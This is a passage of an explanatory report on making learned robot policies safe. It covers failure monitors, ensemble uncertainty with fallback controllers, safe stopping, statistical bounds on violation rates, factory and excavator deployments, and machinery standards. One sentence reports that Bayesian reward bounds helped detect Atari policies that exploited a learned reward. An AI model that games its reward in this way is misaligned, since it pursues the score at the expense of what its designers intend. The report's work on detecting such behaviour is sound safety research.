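With the second rule, only about one alarm in five is real. If each alarm calls a chemist, the chemist will probably start ignoring them. If each alarm instead starts a reliable fallback that takes a few seconds longer, 317 false alarms may be acceptable. Römer and colleagues suggest using either signal where a failure could endanger people.

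The first rule's guarantee limits false alarms to a set rate, between 1% and 10% in these tests, but the rule flagged 16% of successes. This is probably because the tests included objects of new shapes and sizes, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Monitors that watch through cameras

A separate vision-language model can monitor the task rather than the policy. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, trained one on 25 hours of robot recordings and then on a small number of human-labelled ones. From the instruction and camera images, it estimates which stage the task has reached, whether something has failed and whether the task is finished.

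In 40 real trials of packing reels into a tote, the model detected 15 of 18 failures, such as a missed grasp. Preset recovery movements then fixed 13 of the 15, and no recovery was triggered by mistake. The model was worse at detecting failures when labels were scarce. With 52 labelled recordings, it scored 46% on a standard measure of failure detection, while a rival model with the same training scored 59%. With 100, it scored 72% and outperformed the rival.

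Each judgement takes about 0.2 seconds, and the monitor mostly recognises failures that have already happened. Late detection is acceptable for a dropped reel, which the robot can pick up again, but not for a spill. *ReAP* (2026) notes that many vision-based monitors use models with billions of parameters, which need far more computation than a small program that checks each step. *Progress Probes* (2026) avoids a second large model by reading the task's progress from the policy's internal signals. It raises an alarm when progress differs from what is expected based on successful demonstrations.

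Some laboratory hazards don't show up well on camera. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined cameras with smell sensors to detect hazards around a mobile robot chemist. A smell sensor could detect a solvent leak even while the policy performs a familiar movement.

### How SAFE-CHEM switches controllers

SAFE-CHEM, the University of Liverpool system, combines an ensemble with a fallback controller. Jones and colleagues built it in these steps:

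1. The team trained 15 policies for each task. Each policy started from different random weights and used a random quarter of the task's 4,000 demonstrations.
2. When the robot runs, it carries out the average of the policies' actions. For each of the seven components of the action, a program calculates the variance between policies.
3. The team ran the ensemble without a fallback and collected the variances from successful runs. For each component, it set a threshold that 90%, 95% or 99% of those variances fell below.
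4. The program flags a component when at least eight readings in a window of nine or ten steps reach its threshold. If it flags more than two components, the fallback controller takes over.

The fallback is a state machine that moves through fixed stages, such as approaching, grasping and lifting, with a rule for when each one ends. It is slower than the learned policy.

The requirement for eight high readings came from a search over the possible values. The detector's F1 score combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are real. With only one to three high readings required, the score was 0.67, the same as a detector that flags every run would get if half of the runs fail. With eight required, it was between 0.87 and 0.91.

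Jones and colleagues then ran three sets of 100 simulated trials for each combination of task, number of policies and threshold. A safety violation meant dropping the object or tilting it by more than 45°. The table compares one policy with the combination that succeeded most often:

| Task | Success, one policy | Success, best with fallback | Violations, one policy | Violations, same combination with fallback |
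|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 75.7% | 99.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Pick-and-place | 67.7% | 98.3% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Inserting a vial in a rack | 21.3% | 68.0% | 62.3% | 22.7% |

The fallback made the biggest difference in pick-and-place. Without it, five policies succeeded in 63.7% of trials, no better than one policy. Adding it raised success to 98.3%, removing about 95% of the failures. For insertion with five policies, it raised success from 51.7% to 60.0%, removing only about 17% of the failures.

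Using several policies, rather than the fallback, reduced violations during insertion. One ensemble without the fallback had a violation rate of 21.0%, lower than that of any ensemble with it. For lifting, ten policies without the fallback had no violations in 300 trials, though the true rate could still be about 1%.

The 45° limit is also high for an open vial. A vial 20 mm across with 5 mm of space above the liquid starts to spill at about 27°, even without a jolt.

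Jones and colleagues don't report how often the fallback succeeds when it does the whole task alone. If it could succeed in 98% of pick-and-place trials, the learned policy would be adding speed but not reliability.

The researchers also tested pick-and-place on a real arm without further training, running the policies in the simulator, which sent target joint positions to the arm. They describe the transfer as successful but give no success counts, so the test doesn't show how well the alarm works with real sensors and glassware.

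### Why the fallback sometimes failed

Some failures raised no alarm. A policy could leave a vial slightly crooked in the rack while all the other policies agreed with its movements. The variance measures only how much the policies disagree, so it can miss this kind of error. A force sensor in the gripper might help, and Jones and colleagues plan to try one.

The fallback could not recover from other failures. The rack supports only the lower half of the vial, so a vial released at an angle usually toppled out. The fallback could take over after that, but it could not pick up a fallen vial and start again.

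In the lifting task, the fallback occasionally took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. With five policies, violations rose from 1.7% (five trials) without the fallback to 3.7% (eleven trials) with the most relaxed threshold. Chance could explain the rise because the counts are so small, but the team did see the tipping happen.

Adding policies can also cause failures. Without the fallback, insertion succeeded in 55% of trials with ten policies and 42% with fifteen. Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging more policies produced smaller movements, so the robot ran out of time.

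### Choosing the threshold and the delay

The 99% threshold, which switches least often, worked best for lifting, and the 90% threshold, which switches most often, worked best for insertion. This makes sense because the learned policy was already good at lifting but needed much more help with insertion.

An engineer can estimate when switching is worthwhile. Suppose the vial robot's fallback takes 16 extra steps, for a penalty of 16 points, and the penalty for a spill is 160,000 points. Switching is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a spill by more than 16/160,000, or 1 in 10,000. No detector described here can measure a probability that small. If the fallback is safer, the threshold should therefore be strict, and the laboratory should accept many unnecessary switches.

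A strict threshold still depends on which runs the engineer counts as successful. *SafeLab*, a simulated benchmark with 64 laboratory tasks, found that current policies often finish a task unsafely, especially when handling liquids. If the calibration runs include deliveries in which liquid splashed, the program will treat the uncertainty around a splash as normal. The engineer should calibrate only on runs that were successful and safe.

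Waiting for several high uncertainty readings keeps a brief spike from triggering the fallback, but it takes time. At 50 readings a second, eight readings take at least 0.16 seconds, long enough for a dropped vial to fall about 12 cm. The delay is acceptable when uncertainty builds up before a grasp, but too long once the vial is slipping.

### Stopping safely

The simplest fallback is to stop, but stopping can cause an accident. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, sets out the three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, a standard for machinery:

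- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

A category 0 stop cuts the power, so it could drop the vial if the gripper needs power to hold it. A category 2 stop would keep hold of the vial, but the liquid would keep running out if the robot stopped halfway through pouring. To stop safely while pouring, the robot first has to turn the vial upright, slowly enough that the liquid doesn't slosh. An excavator with a rock in its bucket has to slow down gently and lower the load.

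*ARC-2* (2026) makes the same point about a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Stopping is a decision about risk, just as continuing is, and the safest choice may be to finish the movement and leave the patient supported. The paper cites the EU's AI Act, which asks for a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

Where the robot stops matters too. Suppose the vial robot has strayed two steps onto the walkway when the alarm goes off. Somebody uses the walkway every 20 minutes on average, and a chemist takes five minutes to arrive. If the robot waits where it is, the chance that somebody walks into its path is about 22%. If it instead backs out the way it came, which takes five seconds, the chance is about 0.4%.

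Engineers can test in advance when stopping is safe. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid robot in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Cutting the robot's power would make it fall over, so a fallback controller moves it into a stable standing pose instead. They started the fallback in a simulator from thousands of moments in the robot's normal work and recorded whether the robot reached the pose without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a network to predict the result from the robot's current state.

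The riskiest moments were when the robot picked up or put down objects. The fallback didn't account for the surroundings, so the robot's upper body could hit something on the way to the standing pose. In simulation, the strictest threshold correctly classified over 99% of the states where stopping was unsafe, but only 62% of the safe ones. A middle setting correctly classified about 94% of each. On five new runs recorded on a real robot, the figures were 94% for unsafe states and 70% for safe ones.

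The predictor also does worse in conditions it wasn't trained on. When Sun and colleagues made the simulated floor less slippery, the robot tripped in new ways, and the predictor recognised 75% of unsafe states, down from 89%.

The same test would suit SAFE-CHEM. An engineer could start its fallback at thousands of moments during a lift and see which ones lead to a tipped vial. The program could then switch to the fallback before or after those moments.

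### What the fallback has to be able to do

A fallback that finishes the task by fixed rules works only if someone can write those rules. Pick-and-place suits this approach because it has a few clear stages and the simulator supplies the object's exact position. In a real laboratory, a camera would have to estimate that position. If a bad estimate made the policy uncertain, a fallback that uses the same camera will go to the wrong place too.

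Many laboratory jobs are harder to program. For example, replaying a recorded movement never worked on Suzuki and colleagues' tube and powder tasks. A state machine that responds to sensors should do better than a replay, but someone would still have to write rules for finding a tube in a cluttered tray or scooping loose powder. The laboratory may need demonstrations because those rules are hard to write.

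For such jobs, the fallback should do less than the full task. If the task is scooping powder, the fallback only has to level the spoon, lower it over the tray and wait. *Physical AI* distinguishes reaching a safe state from being able to finish the task afterwards, and in many tasks an agent can reach a safe state even if it can't then finish.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) ranks the robot's fallbacks for when no acceptable action is available. The robot first makes a tested safe stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last point where it had an acceptable action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. For an open vial on a walkway, reversing should come first.

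A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation, so the robot must be able to wait safely while they do. When the person hands control back, the robot's uncertainty should be well below the level that set off the alarm, or control may pass back and forth. The laboratory should also record how often each fallback runs, because chemists will soon go back to carrying the vials themselves if the robot stops on every second trip, even if it never spills anything.

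## Deciding whether the agent is safe enough to use

A robot that rarely needs its fallback and has a high success rate may still not be ready for work. A success rate counts all failures equally, however serious they are. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory, they write, and deadly in a hospital.

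### Defining and weighing violations

The testers should define safety violations in writing before the first trial, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss a splash that landed in a tray. Each definition should describe something a sensor or a bystander can check, such as "lost more than 0.1 g of liquid between the benches" rather than "handled the vial carelessly".

The testers should also agree in advance how bad each outcome is. Suppose two vial policies each make 10,000 test trips. A failed delivery loses 20 points, and a spill loses the 160,000 points that matched the laboratory's tolerance earlier:

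| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered safely | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| Stopped without delivering | 198 | 400 |
| Spilled | 2 | 0 |
| Points lost | 323,960 | 8,000 |

Policy A has the higher success rate but loses 40 times as many points. A weighted total shouldn't be the only criterion, though, because enough extra deliveries can offset a spill. The laboratory should also set a limit for each serious kind of violation, such as one spill in 10,000 trips.

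Two spills by A and none by the other policy is also weak evidence that A is worse. If both policies were equally likely to spill, there would still be a one in four chance that A caused both spills.

### How many clean trials are enough

If each trip has a probability p of a violation, and the trips are independent, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the engineer needs enough clean trips to make this chance 5% or less:

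(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

After 300 trials without a violation, as in the lifting trials of ten SAFE-CHEM policies, the engineer can conclude only that the violation rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. One violation raises the total needed to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

At 20 seconds each, 30,000 vial trips take about a week of continuous carrying, not counting refills and return journeys. This is feasible with water and a closed walkway. However, a good policy can easily fail the test. A policy that spills once in 30,000 trips is three times as safe as the laboratory requires, but has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a spill. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy would have to spill only about once in 285,000 trips.

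The count of clean trips also applies to only one version of the policy. If the robot spills on trip 12,000 and the engineer retrains it, the count starts again from zero. An engineer who keeps retraining and retesting will eventually get a clean run by luck. If 20 successive policies each spilled once in 10,000 trips on average, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them passed.

Staging dangerous situations can save a lot of testing time. Suppose somebody steps in front of the vial robot on one trip in 100, and spills happen only then. If the engineer stages 300 encounters with a dummy and none ends in a spill, the spill rate is probably below 1% per encounter, and therefore below one in 10,000 trips. These 300 encounters replace 30,000 ordinary trips, but only if they resemble real encounters and spills happen at no other time. The engineer still needs some ordinary trips to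 check the second assumption.

### Testing in conditions that nobody demonstrated

The formula is valid only if future trips are like the test trips, so the tests should include conditions missing from the demonstrations, such as a trolley on the route, a wet floor, glare on the glass or a thicker liquid. Changing one condition at a time shows the engineer which ones matter. The next step is to test combinations, because a robot may handle either glare or a thick liquid alone but not both together.

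An engineer learns little about other laboratories by repeating trials in one. Suppose one laboratory in 20 has a layout that makes the robot spill every time. An engineer who runs all 300 trials in one laboratory has a 95% chance of choosing one without this layout and recording no spills. With 30 trials in each of ten laboratories, the chance of missing the problem is still 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With only 59 trials, each in a different laboratory, it falls below 5%.

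The mix of test conditions also matters. If 600 of the 30,000 clean trips used a thick liquid, the engineer has shown only that thick liquids spill on fewer than one trip in 200. A laboratory that later switched entirely to thick liquids could rely only on that weaker figure, even with the same robot.

### Two published factory results

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026, emphasising dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In what Gasgoo calls a proof of concept, the robots picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers for the production line,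 succeeding 96% of the time.

The day after the launch, 宋 (2026) reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. If the 96% success rate came from 50 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 86% to just over 99%. If it came from 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even if nothing dangerous happened, 50 attempts would show only that the rate of violations was probably below 6%, while 1,000 would show that it was probably below 0.3%. A dropped bracket and a blow to somebody's hand would also lower the success rate by the same amount.

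Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, told reporters that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer, and he gave no figure for the drop. A combined figure for two plants can also hide a difference between them. Rates of 99% in one and 93% in the other would average 96% over equal numbers of attempts, and nobody could tell which of the two a third plant would resemble.

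The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that, in a trial at the electronics factory, a wheeled humanoid moved boxes for over eight hours at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%. That is about 480 moves and at most about 48 failures, or one every ten minutes. If none of those moves endangered anyone, the rate of safety violations is probably below one in 160 moves. But at 60 moves an hour, a rate of one in 160 would mean a violation every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

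Even that calculation is too favorable, because moves within one shift are not independent. The same people, boxes and lighting were probably there all day, so we may learn little more about unusual conditions from 480 moves than from a few dozen moves on different days. Both results are good evidence that robots can now do useful factory work, but the samples are much too small to show that such a robot is safe beside people.

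### Bounds when the reward is itself an inference

Testers can count harms that they can define, but they may not know how bad each one is. Suppose the engineer has inferred from demonstrations how much the chemist dislikes crossing the walkway. The engineer can count crossings exactly but doesn't know the right penalty for each one, because many penalties fit the same recordings. A policy may therefore look good under the most likely penalty and bad under another.

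Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, deal with this by scoring the policy under many possible rewards:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw a large sample of reward functions, in which those that fit the demonstrations better appear more often.
2. For each one, calculate the policy's shortfall, which is the value of the best possible policy under that reward minus the value of the policy being tested.
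3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. Report one near the top of the list, such as the one that 95% of the sample falls below.

Because a sample might miss some of the worse rewards, they move slightly further up the list than the 95% mark. With N samples, a quantile α of 0.95 and 95% confidence, the position to report is

k = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½

rounded up. For 1,000 samples, this is the 961st shortfall instead of the 950th.

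Recordings of the chemist in two rooms earlier gave probabilities of 2%, 82% and 16% to walkway penalties of 5.1, 6.2 and 8.4. In a third room, the detour takes seven extra steps. A robot that crosses there falls short by w − 7 if w is above 7, and a robot that takes the detour falls short by 7 − w if w is below 7:

| Penalty w | Share of samples | Shortfall if the robot crosses | Shortfall if it takes the detour |
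|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 2% | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6.2 | 82% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8.4 | 16% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Bad case (961st of 1,000) | | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Crossing is better on average but worse in the bad case, so an engineer who cares more about avoiding a serious mistake than about saving a few steps would choose the detour.

Brown and Niekum found the same pattern on a small grid of white and red squares. After one demonstration, the most likely reward made red squares only slightly worse than white ones, so the best policy for that reward could be unsafe if red was really much worse. A policy chosen for its bad-case value avoided red altogether.

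In another test, on 200 random grids where the true reward was known, the bound was rarely below the true shortfall and was much tighter than an older bound that assumes the worst possible weights. With this bound, the robot can ask for more demonstrations until the bad-case shortfall is small. In one example, it needed two demonstrations with this bound and three with the older one.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is the value used for the expert's consistency, which Brown and Niekum call c and which appeared earlier as β. When a fifth of the demonstrated actions were random and the program used c = 50, the bound was often too low. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 kept the bound reliable in these tests. In the vial example, suppose the chemist takes the detour nine times in ten and the program assumes β = 10. It then infers a penalty of about 4.2 and finds no shortfall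 in crossing to save five steps. If the chemist's β is really 1, the penalty is 6.2 and crossing falls short by 1.2 points. More recordings would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

The bound also fails if the features leave out something the expert cares about, because no reward in the sample can then account for it. It assumes an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action, so an error in modelling how liquid sloshes would affect every sampled reward at once. The bound limits the average loss over many trips rather than the number of spills, so the laboratory still needs to count spills.

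The original method is slow because it has to find the best policy for every sampled reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by having someone rank the demonstrations. If recording j is better than recording i, the probability of that ranking under a reward R is

e^(βR(j)) / (e^(βR(i)) + e^(βR(j)))

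where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of the two recordings. The program only has to add up rewards along existing recordings, so it could draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues used it on Atari games and report that the bounds helped detect policies that exploited the learned reward. Atari images are far more complex than a small grid, but a game has no bystanders.

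### Bedrock's operator-free excavators

A developer can release a policy in stages, keeping a person present until the evidence is good enough to rely on the policy alone. Bedrock Robotics did this with excavators, using a system that Sundt Construction's operators helped to teach. The company tested the excavators for a year on working sites under human supervision. In August 2026, it announced that they were digging with nobody in the cab (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). The customers' projects include a water treatment facility in Nevada and a large earthmoving site in Texas.

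The first jobs are fairly simple, such as clearing earth and making rough cuts before more detailed work. Kevin Peterson, the chief technology officer, told Oitzman that Bedrock was deploying only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. The company advertises same-day installation on a contractor's existing fleet, but Peterson expected that to begin later in the year. Starting with new machines is sensible because older ones would add differences in wear and hydraulic response. Bedrock also plans more delicate tasks and teams of machines. Each would need its own tests, because safe digging in open ground is weak evidence that a machine can dig safely beside a buried pipe.

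According to Construction Dive, the excavator stops automatically when it senses a person or object too close to it, or when it detects a fault. Its sensors cover all directions around it. If it gets stuck, it contacts a person. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine works only in conditions the company has approved.

A rule that stops the machine when a person gets too close must set the distance according to how fast the bucket and the person move. Suppose the bucket swings at 5 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the bucket then takes 1.5 seconds to brake evenly. The bucket travels 2.5 + 3.75 = 6.25 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 3.2 metres in that time. The machine would have to start reacting when the person is about 9.5 metres from the bucket, plus a margin for sensor error. The rule would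 still fail if dust or a pile of earth hid the person.

Nearly all of the published evidence comes from Bedrock and its customers. Boris Sofman, the chief executive, told Construction Dive that the company had rigorously tested its sensors and models, but neither Construction Dive nor Oitzman gives the hours worked, the stopping distance or the number of incidents. Construction Dive does cite an outside body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars were in fewer crashes than cars with human drivers. Many of Bedrock's early staff came from Waymo, but Waymo's record with cars is not evidence that Bedrock's excavators are safe.

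Even a year of supervised work without an accident might be weak evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose ten excavators each worked 2,000 hours that year without hitting anyone. From those 20,000 hours, the company could be 95% confident only that the machines hit someone less than once in about 6,700 hours. A fleet of 100 working 2,000 hours each could still hit up to 30 people a year.

The safety record also depends on the supervisors' interventions. If a supervisor stopped the bucket before it reached someone, the agent didn't avoid that accident by itself. A company that wants to remove the supervisor should publish how often people intervened and what would probably have happened otherwise. It should also compare the agent's record, with those interventions counted, to that of human operators, who are not perfectly safe either. Bedrock says construction workers make up 7.5% of the US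 workforce and suffer 20% of workplace deaths.

### What law and standards require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any system that uses machine learning, has "self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function before the manufacturer can sell it. It is less clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. A learned policy that only moves the arm may also fall outside the requirement if a conventional system handles safety functions such as the emergency stop, which gives manufacturers a good reason to separate the two.

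The regulation also requires that an autonomous machine stay within its defined task and space, and that people can correct it at any time to keep it safe. Mobile machines such as excavators must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. A supervisor must be able to stop them remotely. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and justify the design, but the regulation doesn't set a maximum rate of violations. It doesn't apply to Bedrock's sites in Nevada and Texas.

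ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is voluntary, but manufacturers widely use it to show that they meet legal requirements. Its two parts cover the robot and the complete application, including the tool and workspace. The 2025 revision made the requirements for safety functions more explicit and incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe beside people when it holds a sponge may be unsafe when it holds a knife.

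Safety functions on industrial robots often must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by trial alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or over 340 years for one robot running continuously. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a conventional circuit from the known failure rates of its parts and the backups that take over when one fails. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network. The usual solution is to have the network generate movements while a separate, certified system limits the speed or stops the machine.

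For example, earlier versions of Gemini Robotics could detect people entering the work area and stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would need a certified sensor to do the same job. Such a sensor could stop the vial robot's arm when someone came near, but it wouldn't detect acid running down the outside of the glass.

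The gap is widest for humanoids that work without fences. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects these robots within 18 months and argues that the standards are nowhere near ready. He also says a demonstration video shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells training data, told Koetsier that humanoid developers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in building systems to learn from every failure. Cass has a commercial interest in that view. A developer could answer his claim by publishing its failures, the conditions in which they happened and the number of trials.
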